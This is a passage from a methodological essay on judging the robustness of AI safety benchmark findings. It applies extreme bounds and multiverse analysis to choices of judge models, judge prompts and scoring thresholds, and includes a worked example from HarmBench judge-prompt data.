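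The calculation does not apply when the next option comes from a different pool than the options already tested. Testing a hundred paraphrases on one judge model gives no information about another. In Messing's data, wording alone hardly mattered and the choice of judge model mattered a great deal, so even a very long list of wordings would have missed most of the problem.

Regressions also have a safeguard that benchmarks lack. Leamer joked about explaining national income with the number of presidential sneezes. In a large sample, the coefficient on sneezes would be close to zero, and including them would hardly move the focus coefficient. An absurd judge prompt, however, can erase a difference between models. If it tells the judge to label every response harmful, the rate is 100 percent for every model. A long enough list will contain such a prompt, and then almost any finding will count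 as fragile. Adding more prompts can't change that verdict, so the stopping point indeed no longer matters, but only because the test can no longer separate robust findings from fragile ones.

Long lists of more sensible options have given mixed results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a study of how much news outlets around the world report on China. All the estimates from its 144 combinations of choices had the same sign as the original. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) had AI agents study whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Reviewers approved 4,392 of the agents' analyses, which included both positive and negative effects. An evaluator therefore needs a long list of configurations and a reason for admitting each one.

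### Measuring the same thing

The most basic justification for a set of configurations is that they all measure the same quantity. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, make this a formal requirement, because otherwise results may differ because the configurations address different questions. They also point out that the set need not contain every combination of options, since some may be invalid or redundant.

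*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) shows that a result can look fragile when analysts ignore this requirement and pool answers to different questions. Researchers who study how much union membership raises wages disagree about whether occupation and industry influence who joins a union or, like occupation in the schooling example, are part of the effect. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, one in five gave a negative estimate and the result failed the usual standards of robustness. Okubo then separated the specifications by the causal assumptions behind them. Under one of the seven sets of assumptions, no choice of controls could identify the effect. Under each of the other six, the effect was positive and statistically significant.

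In a safety benchmark, the definition of harm can cause the same confusion. If a model often gives fragments of dangerous advice, its harm rate will be high under a definition that covers any usable part of an answer and low under one that covers only responses someone could act on as they stand. Both rates may be accurate. Paraphrases of one definition belong in the same set, but these two definitions need separate sets unless the headline finding is meant to cover both.

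Lakens (2026) takes this reasoning further, arguing that 13 ways to analyze a replication study answer different questions and that a researcher with a specific philosophy of science has only one coherent choice. A benchmark headline such as "the model refuses harmful requests" is far too vague to single out one judge prompt, and even a precise definition of harm can be worded in many ways. The admissible set for a benchmark therefore has more than one member, which an extreme bounds test requires.

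Requiring every configuration to measure the same quantity still admits bad instruments, since a judge can be given the right definition and apply it poorly. The requirement can also exclude good instruments. For example, a developer might define harm in such detail that only the company's own judge prompt fits, though the headline finding would then have to include that definition.

### Agreement with human labels

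An evaluator can test a judge by having people label a sample of responses and checking how often the judge agrees with their labels. Excluding judges that rarely agree keeps them from setting the bounds, roughly as Granger and Uhlig's rule does for regressions that fit very poorly.

The standard needs care because a single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors are false alarms or misses. Suppose human labelers find 60 harmful responses among 400, a rate of 15 percent, and the evaluator admits any judge that agrees with them at least 90 percent of the time. An admitted judge can make up to 40 errors. It would label 25 percent of responses harmful if all 40 were false alarms, and 5 percent if all 40 were misses. A judge that labels every response safe would agree with the humans 85 percent of the time.

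Separate standards for misses and false alarms work better. If every admitted judge catches at least 90 percent of the harmful responses and flags at most 10 percent of the safe ones, the measured rate of harmful responses must lie between 13.5 and 23.5 percent. Most of that range comes from false alarms, because safe responses far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering the limit on false alarms to 2 percent reduces the top of the range to 16.7 percent.

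Agreement also limits how far a comparison can move. If a judge agrees with the humans on a share *a* of each model's responses, its rate for each model is within 1 − *a* of the human rate, and the difference between two models is within 2(1 − *a*) of the human difference. A 10-point lead in the human labels therefore can't reverse under any judge that agrees on more than 95 percent of each model's responses. This guarantee covers only the responses that people have labeled, and a judge is needed only when some responses are unlabeled.

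The analogy with fit is therefore imperfect. Fit can be calculated from data the regression already uses, but human labels cost money and usually cover only a sample. With 200 labeled responses, a measured agreement of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a cutoff at 90 percent will admit some judges and reject others by luck. The labels also depend on the labelers and their instructions. A judge that is accurate on chemistry may disagree with the labelers because it flagged a dangerous recipe that they missed, and it would be wrong to exclude it for that disagreement. Labels can also test only the scoring, because there is no correct answer against which to check a sampling setting or a system prompt.

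Choosing the judge with the best agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Linde and colleagues reanalyzed a study that measured politicians' personality traits from text. The original researchers had tried several methods and kept the language model with the highest F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines misses and false alarms. Linde and colleagues instead admitted a range of methods, arguing that a modest lead on F1 does not show which texts a method gets wrong. This mattered because two of the language models they ran gave much lower estimates than the other methods. One model also failed to classify more than half of the texts, and failures were more common for some political parties than for others. An evaluator should therefore also require a judge to return a usable label for nearly every response from each model under test.

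Sociologists have had a similar argument about weighting regressions by fit. Okubo recounts that Adam Slez proposed such weights, and Cristobal Young replied that one model in Slez's own example received 94 percent of the weight. Admitting only the judge with the best agreement would similarly reduce the admissible set to one judge.

### Deployment, common practice and the informed critic

A test whose settings match a deployed service is relevant to the people who use that service. If a chatbot samples its answers with some randomness, the evaluator should do the same in at least some configurations. But a developer that admits only its own service's settings leaves out attackers, who will choose whatever settings suit them, and customers who call the model without the standard system prompt. Deployment also gives no guidance on which judge to use, because the judge is part of the test.

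Common practice does cover judges. Sara Steegen and colleagues, who introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016, partly justified their alternatives by showing that the researchers they were criticizing had made the same choices in earlier papers. Such precedent is good evidence that a competent person might choose an option, but it doesn't show that the option is good. Leamer observed that economists often inherit their list of variables from "whatever list the first researcher happened to select," and benchmark designers can copy a judge prompt just as easily. Relying on common practice also excludes anything new, such as a judge released last month, which has few users however well it agrees with human labels.

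Asking what an informed critic would insist on can catch problems that nobody in the developer's own circle takes seriously. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give an example of what may happen otherwise in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three data sets under many specifications and concluded that any link between digital technology use and adolescents' well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the choices, ran their own set of specifications on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Despite its size, the original analysis lacked the specifications that its critics cared about.

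A hostile critic may insist on any configuration that produces a bad result, and critics can only object to problems they have thought of. Leamer suggested that researchers act as their own critics by asking, before they see the data, what they would do if the estimate had the wrong sign. If they would add a particular variable, it should be in the analysis from the start. Likewise, a developer who would blame the judge prompt for a rate of 30 percent should add its preferred prompt before anyone runs the test.

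Deployment, practice and criticism are most useful as sources of candidate configurations. A candidate from any of these sources should still have to measure the right quantity and use a judge that meets the standard for agreement.

### Published criteria

Steegen and colleagues (2016) asked for "different reasonable choices for data processing," which leaves open what makes a choice reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) complain in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that the 2016 paper gave very little guidance on this.

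Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson argued in 2020 that specifications should be theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. Their paper was about the specification curve, a plot that shows estimates in order of size along with the choices behind each. A judge prompt would meet the first condition if it followed from the definition of harm, and a judge would meet the second if it passed the test against human labels. Non-redundancy matters less for extreme bounds, because a duplicate can't change the highest or lowest value, although it still costs money to run. Simonsohn and colleagues also advised leaving out specifications that are "unambiguously inferior" to others. By that standard, an evaluator who only suspects that one judge is worse than another has to keep both.

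Del Giudice and Gangestad developed the fullest scheme. They ask whether the alternatives differ in how well they measure the concept, in which effect they estimate, or in how precisely they estimate it. The answers sort each decision into one of these types:

| Type of decision | What the researcher knows | What to do | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (E) | The alternatives should give practically the same answer | Put them in one set | The order of examples in a judge prompt |
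| Non-equivalent (N) | Some alternatives are better, or they answer different questions | Drop the worse ones, or analyze them separately | A judge that reads the response, against a search for phrases such as "I can't help" |
| Uncertain (U) | The alternatives may differ, but nobody knows which is better | Analyze them separately, as an exploration | Two judge models with similar accuracy but opposite errors |

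They tried the scheme on simulated data about inflammation and depression, where they knew the true effect was 0.20. Mechanically combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of controls and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, so a researcher would probably have concluded there was no effect. Sorting the decisions reduced the 1,216 specifications to two sets of six, which differed only in whether the regression controlled for fatigue, a question the hypothetical researchers could not settle. In the set without fatigue, which matched the process that had generated the data, all six estimates were between 0.14 and 0.16. They fell short of 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. In the set that controlled for fatigue, the estimates ran from −0.04 to 0.01.

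Separating uncertain decisions makes a big difference to an average, but it can't change an extreme bounds verdict. The lowest value is −0.04 whether or not the researcher pools the two sets, so the finding is fragile either way. Reporting the sets separately has no downside and lets readers see that the whole disagreement is about fatigue. A benchmark evaluator can likewise give separate bounds for each option in an uncertain choice and require the finding to hold under all of them.

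The scheme is harder to apply than it looks. Linde and colleagues had trouble deciding whether to class their choice of language model as equivalent or non-equivalent. They settled on equivalent, gave their reasons and acknowledged that others might object. Judge prompts add a further problem, because an evaluator can easily assume that two wordings are equivalent when they are not. Wording alone produced Zhang's 24-point swing. It therefore seems safer to treat any wording as uncertain until somebody has compared it with others on the same responses.

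Rohrer and colleagues doubt that such distinctions will produce agreement, because the distinctions depend on what each researcher knows about the subject and statistics. They warn that "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse." In the worst case, a researcher will decide whether two options are equivalent based on which answer supports the result.

### What the set is for

Some of these disputes arise because people want different things from a multiverse analysis. In *IPMAN*, a paper on how to plot these analyses, Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) distinguish two views. On the estimate-centric view, the collection of estimates can be interpreted by itself, so a researcher can draw a conclusion from how many are significant. On the specification-centric view, an estimate can be interpreted only together with the choices that produced it. They favor the specification-centric view,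 and cite a review by Martin Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses took the estimate-centric one.

They add that Leamer showed no interest in how different specifications lead to different estimates. That criticism fits the two numbers that extreme bounds analysis reports, but it is harsh on Leamer, who wanted economists to report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions and compared five priors side by side.

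The sharpest recent dispute over which specifications to include was in political science. Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas calculated 3.6 billion estimates on four topics and reported that even the sign of many well-studied effects was uncertain. Katrin Auspurg replied that most of the specifications were poor. According to Okubo, Auspurg wrote rules for which specifications are justified, and only 1,152 of 92,160 (1.25 percent) in one application met them. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that what counts as justified "is itself heavily contested." Okubo thinks both sides have a point. Anyone can check from the specification whether a regression uses an inferior estimator, but whether a control variable is a cause or a consequence of the treatment depends on how the world works. Benchmarks raise both kinds of question. It's easy to check whether a judge returns usable labels, but people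 can reasonably disagree about whether half a recipe for a poison is harmful.

Rohrer and colleagues describe three uses of a multiverse, and each calls for a different set of configurations. A critic who wants to show that a developer had room to pick a flattering number should include whatever the developer might plausibly have run, even under different definitions of harm. A developer trying to persuade skeptics should include the configurations they would ask for. Someone who wants to know whether the claim is true should include only configurations that measure what the claim describes. A set built for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. For example, the critic's set may show that the developer could have published a much lower or higher rate, but it doesn't show that the claim is fragile under the definition of harm in the headline.

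Rohrer and colleagues also discuss an interpretation in which any result that occurs in even one analysis counts as possible. Extreme bounds analysis relies on this interpretation, which makes sense only if every analysis in the set is justified, because a reader who rejects an analysis has no reason to accept its result as possible. One unjustified configuration in a thousand barely affects an average, but it can change the verdict of an extreme bounds test. The configurations therefore have to be screened more strictly than for most other methods.

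### Configurations proposed by AI agents

AI agents can now produce candidates far faster than people can review them. Miao and colleagues gave each agent a data set, a question and a persona (a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state). The agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results grew further apart with each round, and further still when they chose what to report.

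To map the possible analyses of the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added agents with no stated belief and reviewed every candidate instead of only the final choices. Of more than 6,000 candidates, 4,392 remained after review, and about 71 percent of these gave a negative estimate. The middle 95 percent of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. The exercise cost about $100, or less than two cents per specification.

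The agents' beliefs affected which analyses they ran. Analyses that measured immigration by yearly flows tended to give positive results, and the odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for agents with pro-immigration views as for agents with opposing views. An evaluator could use this bias by telling some agents to defend a safety finding and others to attack it. Together they would probably test a wider range of configurations than agents with neutral instructions.

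The weak point is the review, because reviewers often disagreed. An AI reviewer approved 86 percent of the 160 analyses that the agents chose to report. Human experts then examined 40 of these, with three experts for each, and a majority approved 78 percent. Agreement among the experts was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority in only 28 of the 40 cases. With other reviewers, the set of 4,392 might have been quite different.

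A second experiment had similar results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three data sets. An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected a third of them, including 57 percent of the runs by agents encouraged to search for a supportive result and 23 percent of the runs by neutral agents. The agents' instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and the most eager agents, depending on the data set.

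Benchmark evaluators can test a new judge prompt on responses that people have already labeled, whereas a reviewer of regressions has to form an opinion about each method. But evaluators can't use those labels to choose a definition of harm. More generally, *Agentic Path Maps*, another 2026 paper on AI-assisted analysis, describes human interpretation as essential because there is no "correct" multiverse. It seems sensible to let agents propose configurations and let people decide which to admit.

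### Narrowing the set and padding it

A developer can protect a finding by testing only configurations that are almost the same. Linde and colleagues imagine a researcher who calculates the average of a billion numbers a million times, each time leaving out one number close to the average. The results would agree almost perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence of robustness. Similarly, a developer could vary only the random seed and the punctuation of the judge prompt, then report that the finding survived 10,000 configurations. The number of configurations is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test was. Linde and colleagues recommend varying a mix of decisions about which data to use, how to measure the concept and how to analyze the results. For a benchmark, that would mean varying the judge, the way the model is run and the statistical analysis.

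Dropping one inconvenient judge is simple and hard to notice, and a developer can nearly always give a respectable reason for it. For example, it may be reasonable to exclude any judge that scores every model near the ceiling, but a developer who thinks of this rule only after seeing the scores has probably chosen it because of its effect on the result.

A critic can abuse the set in the opposite direction, by adding poor configurations until the finding fails. Linde and colleagues call this "flooding the zone." A few unjustified options are enough to make most of the set poor. With five choices of two options each, and only one justified option per choice, 31 of the 32 combinations are poor. Del Giudice and Gangestad find a real example in Orben and Przybylski's study, which measured well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items. One full questionnaire has 25 items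 and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 would mean no noise, while a single item from it has a reliability of about 0.14.

Under an extreme bounds rule, a finding counts as fragile if it fails in even one admissible configuration. A critic can therefore discredit a finding by getting a single unreasonable configuration admitted, and a developer can protect one by getting a single reasonable configuration excluded.

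Miao and colleagues propose a statistic that can expose a different abuse, choosing one flattering configuration for the headline result. Their m-value is twice the share of analyses in the set whose results are at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction. If 3 of 200 admissible configurations give a harmful-response rate as low as the developer's, the m-value is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03. When they compared analyses by human research teams with their agents' set, 13.5 percent of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05. But whoever chooses the set can change the m-value. In the example above, a critic could halve it by adding 200 configurations with harsh judge prompts.

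### Remedies

Registering the set of configurations before the test prevents the evaluator from dropping a judge because of its results. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a multidisciplinary guide to multiverse analysis, covers registration and checks that the analyses are defensible and equivalent. Linde and colleagues prefer a registered report, in which independent experts review the plan before anyone runs it. The experts can remove options they find implausible or redundant, so this format protects against padding the set as well as narrowing it.

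Registration shows when the evaluator chose the set, but it doesn't make a bad set good. It is also weaker for benchmarks than for a survey that nobody has conducted yet, because a developer has the model and can try every judge in private before registering the ones that gave good results. Fresh requests from an outside evaluator would make this harder. Because new judge models appear often, the plan should register the standard a judge has to meet along with the judges' names, so that a later evaluator can admit new judges under the same standard.

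When evaluators write down their reasons, readers can argue with each decision. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer the worry about cherry-picking by requiring researchers to publish their grounds for calling alternatives equivalent or not, rather than just asserting it. A reader can then check whether the evaluator applied each reason consistently. If a developer excludes a judge for flagging 4 percent of safe responses, every other judge with a false alarm rate that high should be excluded too, including any that made the developer's model look good. Written reasons won't settle a dispute about how to define harm, but readers will be able to see that the disagreement is over the definition.

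The most promising remedy is to let the developer, a critic and a regulator each submit a set. It follows the same logic as Leamer's five priors and Okubo's separate causal assumptions. Suppose that a developer claims its model is safer than a rival, and the three sets give these invented bounds for the difference between the two harmful-response rates:

| Set | Lowest | Highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
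| Developer | 6 points | 14 points | Robust |
| Regulator | 4 points | 15 points | Robust |
| Critic | −3 points | 15 points | Fragile |

If the finding had been robust under all three sets, nobody would need to agree on which set was best. But the configurations that reverse it appear only in the critic's set, so the parties can argue about those configurations instead of about robustness in general.

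This arrangement gives the critic a veto unless all submissions have to pass the same tests, so the parties should agree on the definition of harm and the standard for judges before anyone submits a set. It also costs more, and the regulator may lack the expertise to contribute much. If the regulator publishes a set and never changes it, developers may tune their models to it. These problems don't justify letting the developer choose alone, as usually happens now.

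### A completed set for a harmful-request benchmark

The following invented example combines these remedies. The claim is that model A's share of harmful responses is at least 5 percentage points lower than model B's when users send the benchmark's 400 harmful requests directly. A response counts as harmful if someone could act on it as it stands. On a labeled sample of each model's responses, a judge must catch at least 90 percent of the harmful ones, flag at most 2 percent of the safe ones and return a usable label at least 99 percent of the time. The parties agreed on all this before proposing any options.

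The admitted options give 96 configurations (2 system-prompt settings × 2 sampling settings × 3 judge models × 4 judge prompts × 2 thresholds), and the evaluator runs both models in each.

| Choice | Option | Proposed by | Decision | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | All 400 requests | Developer | Fixed | The claim names them |
| Items | A random 50 of the 400 | Critic | Exclude | Adds only sampling error |
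| Prompt format | Each model's standard system prompt | Developer | Admit | Matches the chat services |
| Prompt format | No system prompt | Critic | Admit | Business customers can use the models this way |
| Sampling | Always the most likely text | Developer | Admit | Common in published research |
| Sampling | Each chat service's own setting, five responses per request | Regulator | Admit | Matches what users receive |
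| Scaffold | None | Developer | Fixed | The claim covers direct requests only |
| Scaffold | Splits each request among several copies of the model | Critic | Exclude | Would need a separate claim about agents |
| Judge model | P, Q and R | One by each party | Admit | All meet the standard with every admitted prompt and threshold |
| Judge model | S | Critic | Exclude | Flags 9 percent of safe responses |
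| Judge model | Model A itself | Developer | Exclude | May favor its own responses |
| Judge prompt | Four paraphrases of the agreed definition | Regulator | Admit | Same definition, and nobody knows which wording is best |
| Judge prompt | Counts any usable part of an answer as harmful | Critic | Separate set | Uses a broader definition of harm |
| Judge prompt | Searches for refusal phrases | Developer | Exclude | Measures refusal, not harm |
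| Scoring threshold | Harmful from 3 out of 5, or from 4 out of 5 | Regulator | Admit both | No evidence favors either, so the report gives bounds for each |
| Combining responses | Average over the five responses | Developer | Fixed | The claim is about the share of responses |
| Combining responses | Any harmful response among five | Critic | Separate set | Gives a rate per request |

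## Running the configurations and computing the bounds

The evaluator can cover all 96 configurations in the invented set at the end of the previous section by generating responses only four times, once for each combination of system prompt and sampling setting. The judge model, judge prompt and scoring threshold affect only how a response is labeled, so the evaluator can save the responses and score the same text in 24 ways.

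### Generating once and scoring many times

For two models and 400 requests, with one response per request under one sampling setting and five under the other, this plan requires 9,600 responses. Generating new ones for every configuration would require 230,400. Judging still requires 115,200 calls, because three judge models read each response under four prompts. The two thresholds require no extra calls, since the evaluator applies both to the same score out of 5. UK AISI's Inspect tool already supports this approach, and its *Scoring Workflow* documentation explains how to run a benchmark without scoring it and then apply several judge models to the saved log.

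Reusing responses also makes the comparison between judges cleaner. If two judges read different responses, some of their disagreement may come from the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompts and scorers of five public safety benchmarks and combined every set of prompts with every scorer. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers read that answer. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the other four scorers labeled between 12 and 45 percent of responses unsafe. The benchmark's own scorer labeled 97 percent of them unsafe. Since the responses were identical, only the scoring can explain the gap. (The scorers also define harm differently, so most of them would not belong in one admissible set.)

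Testing every combination of options is called crossing. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline would need only 9 configurations instead of 96, but it misses effects that appear only in combination. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points at the baseline, by 3 with another judge model and by 4 with another judge prompt. If the effects of the two changes added up, the lead with both would be 1 point. But the new judge may score unusually strictly under the new prompt, and the lead could be −2. This is a realistic worry, because wording in Messing's data mattered much more in combination with particular judges than it did on average. When the full set is too large to run, it makes sense to cross all the scoring choices, which can reuse existing responses, and test fewer combinations of the choices that require new ones.

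### From labels to bounds

Once the labels are in, the calculation is short.

1. In each configuration, subtract one model's score from the other's on every request, and average the differences. This is the focus quantity for a comparison. For a claim about a level, average the one model's scores.
2. Find the lowest and highest of these averages. They are the extreme bounds.
3. Calculate a standard error for each configuration.
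4. Widen the bounds to allow for sampling error.

Taking the difference on each request matters because two models tend to fail on the same requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to giving two students the same exam instead of exams from different years. The standard error for such paired scores, as given in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is

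√( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

where *d*ᵢ is the difference on request *i*, *d̄* is the average difference and *n* is the number of requests. As an invented example, let model A give harmful responses to 50 of 400 requests and model B to 82, with 30 requests in common. A's lead is 8 points, and its standard error is 2.1 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate sets of requests would give 2.6. The same paper also covers requests that come in related groups, such as paraphrases of one another.

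The simplest method for step 4 is essentially Levine and Renelt's, which takes the lowest value of *d̄* − 1.96*s* and the highest value of *d̄* + 1.96*s* over all configurations, where *s* is the standard error in each. *Inference on Union Bounds* (Bei, 2024) notes that this range is valid but can be much wider than necessary, especially when the configurations give similar results.

An evaluator who tests 96 configurations doesn't need the usual correction for multiple tests. That correction guards against one of many tests succeeding by chance, but a finding counts as robust only if it holds in all 96 configurations.

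### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

McAleer and Veall's objection that the bounds are themselves estimates applies to benchmarks too, and sampling error tends to push the bounds apart. If 12 configurations all have a true harmful-response rate of 15 percent, and the evaluator measures each on a separate sample of 400 requests, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. On average, the highest of the 12 estimates will be 17.9 percent and the lowest 12.1 percent, a swing of nearly 6 points even though the choice of configuration makes no difference.

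With *K* configurations that have the same true value and independent errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)] × *s*

where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.63 for 12 and about 2.5 for 96. Messing uses the same expression to calculate how much a developer can gain by choosing the best of many attempts. Before one launch, a developer had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, and published only the top scorer. If a single judge with a single prompt replaced the voters, 27 attempts would add an expected 56 points to a model's rating on the matches that Messing analyzed. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32.

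Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain that when an experiment compares several treatments, the one with the best result may be truly better or may have been lucky in that sample, and usually it is some of both. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the problem is worst with many close competitors.

In an extreme bounds test, luck raises the highest estimate and lowers the lowest one, so the measured range is too wide on average. A small, noisy test is therefore biased toward classifying findings as fragile. Economists more often write about the opposite case, where luck makes the range too narrow. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) considers a quantity that has to satisfy several sets of bounds at once, so the researcher keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper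 bound. An evaluator who borrows a method from that literature will correct in the wrong direction, and *A Negative Correlation Strategy for Bracketing in Difference-in-Differences* (2020) cautions that the resulting interval tends to miss the truth too often.

Using the same requests and responses in every configuration reduces the false swing. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually difficult requests, the rate rises in every configuration, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates stays about the same. Only errors that differ between configurations inflate the swing. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9 between configurations, the false swing would shrink from 5.8 points to 1.8.

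The bootstrap accounts for this shared error without assuming its size. The evaluator draws 400 requests at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all its labels, from both models and every configuration. The evaluator then recalculates the focus quantity in each configuration, records the new lowest and highest values, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the recorded values shows how uncertain each bound is, and the difference between their average and the original bound gives a rough estimate of the bias. If the highest rate in the real data is 20.0 percent and the bootstrap maximums average 20.8 percent, the bias is about 0.8 points and the corrected bound is 19.2 percent.

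When several configurations nearly tie for the highest value, the ordinary bootstrap can give intervals that miss the true value too often, as Bei explains. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected maximum did best when the alternatives were far apart, the bootstrap often did well when the differences were moderate, and splitting the data (choosing the winner on one part and measuring it on the other) did best when the alternatives were nearly the same.

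It seems sensible to start with the simple widened range. If the finding holds even there, the evaluator can stop, because that range is, if anything, too wide. If the finding fails only because of the added margin, a better method or more requests may settle the question. Bei's free software package produces intervals that extend up to 43 percent less beyond the estimated bounds than those of other methods.

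None of these methods corrects for configurations that the evaluator never tried.

### Twelve judge prompts on HarmBench

Zhang's study of judge prompts is a good example to work through because it reports every model's rate under every prompt. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most likely text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under each of 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the behavior in the request.

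Six of the prompts were "atomic" and asked the judge to break each response into separate claims and label the response harmful if any claim met the definition. The other six were "holistic" and asked for one overall assessment. Half the prompts in each group told the judge that it was a safety expert, and half used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. Zhang left out the 4.6 percent of cases in which the judge failed to return a usable label.

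DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing, 24.2 points (from 13.3 to 37.5 percent), and GPT-4.1 had the smallest, 2.1 points. Much of the variation came from wording alone, since versions of the same combination differed by up to 20.1 points. Zhang also gives bootstrap intervals for the swings, such as 20.4 to 28.7 points for DeepSeek V3, and treats an interval that excludes zero as a sign that the disagreement is real. Excluding zero is weak evidence, because a swing can't be negative and random error alone will usually make it positive, but 24 points is far more than random error could explain.

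Zhang does not report bounds on the differences between models, so the bounds in this table are calculated from the published rates, in percentage points. A positive number means the first model had the higher harmful-response rate. The last column is Zhang's bootstrap result, the share of 1,000 resamples in which the two models ranked in opposite orders on at least two prompts.

| Pair | Lowest difference | Highest difference | Resamples with a reversal |
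|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 minus GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 32.3 | 1% or less |
| GLM-5 minus Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 11.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 minus GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 minus MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 minus GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 minus Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | 0.6 | 67.9% |
| GLM-5 minus Sonnet 4.6 | −1.8 | 7.2 | 83.6% |

DeepSeek V3 has a higher harmful-response rate than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, so that order is robust. Allowing for sampling error widens the range of the difference to roughly 6 to 38 points, which still excludes zero. This range is probably too wide, because the published table has no labels for individual requests and the estimate therefore can't use pairing. A claim that DeepSeek V3's rate is below 25 percent would not be robust, since it is true under six of the prompts and false under the other six. A claim that its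 rate is at least 10 points above GPT-4.1's would pass by a tenth of a point on the estimates alone, but fail once the range includes sampling error.

GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 are much closer. GLM-5 has the higher rate under nine prompts, Sonnet 4.6 has the higher rate under two, and they tie under one. Both reversals and the tie occur under holistic prompts. If the evaluator admits only the atomic prompts, the difference ranges from 2.1 to 7.2 points, and the finding that GLM-5 is less safe is robust judging by the point estimates alone. With only the holistic prompts, the difference ranges from −1.8 to 1.2 points. An evaluator who excludes the holistic prompts would need a reason that doesn't depend on this result, such as poorer agreement with human labels. Zhang collected no human labels. The atomic result is also uncertain, because the standard error of the 2.1-point difference is about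 1.8 points without pairing.

Kimi K2.5 has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.6 under 11 of the 12 prompts, often by 4 points or more. Under the remaining prompt its rate is 0.6 points higher, a difference of two or three responses out of about 380. This one reversal is enough to make the finding fragile under Leamer's rule.

The bootstrap results mostly agree with the bounds, but they also show how much a reversal depends on chance when the lowest difference between two models is near zero. In the published table, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 tie under one prompt and never change places, yet they reverse in more than half of the resamples. The reversal between Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 disappears in about a third of the resamples. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 reverse in 11 percent, even though the lowest difference between them is 3.0 points. Reporting only the signs of the bounds would hide this uncertainty.

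Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern with other models and benchmarks. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest of their 13 models in every comparison, while the rank of a model trained for finance spanned nine places. Models that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe keep their ranks, and those in the middle change places.

Zhang's second analysis, which used three judge models, shows why crossing matters. Each judge had its own prompts, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 judged under the third version of every prompt, and Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2 divided the rest. GLM-5 labeled 14.2 percent of responses harmful on average, and Sonnet 4.6 labeled 7.9 percent. But in the main analysis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17 percent under those same third versions, so GLM-5 was apparently the more lenient of the two when they had the same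 prompts, despite its higher rate in the second analysis.

The main analysis also has limits. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek V3's true rate is closer to 13 or 37 percent, or which prompts belong in the admissible set. Each model answered each request only once, so the bootstrap doesn't include variation between repeated responses. Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own responses, which Zhang doesn't list as a limitation but which affects every comparison involving that model. If leniency toward its own responses lowered its rate by 3 points under every prompt, the corrected range for GLM-5 minus Sonnet 4.6 would be −4.8 to 4.2 instead of −1.8 to 7.2.

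### Spending a limited budget

Messing's safety application, whose 141 responses came from 36 prompts in the AILuminate benchmark, gives an idea of where money is well spent. Messing projected the standard error of the average score for 360 possible designs and compared each with the usual practice of one judge and one prompt:

| Design | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer responses, more judges | Same | 9% |
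| 141 responses, 3 judge prompts, 3 judge models | 9 times | 49% |
| 141 responses, 5 judge prompts, 3 judge models, 8 repetitions | 120 times | A further 5% |

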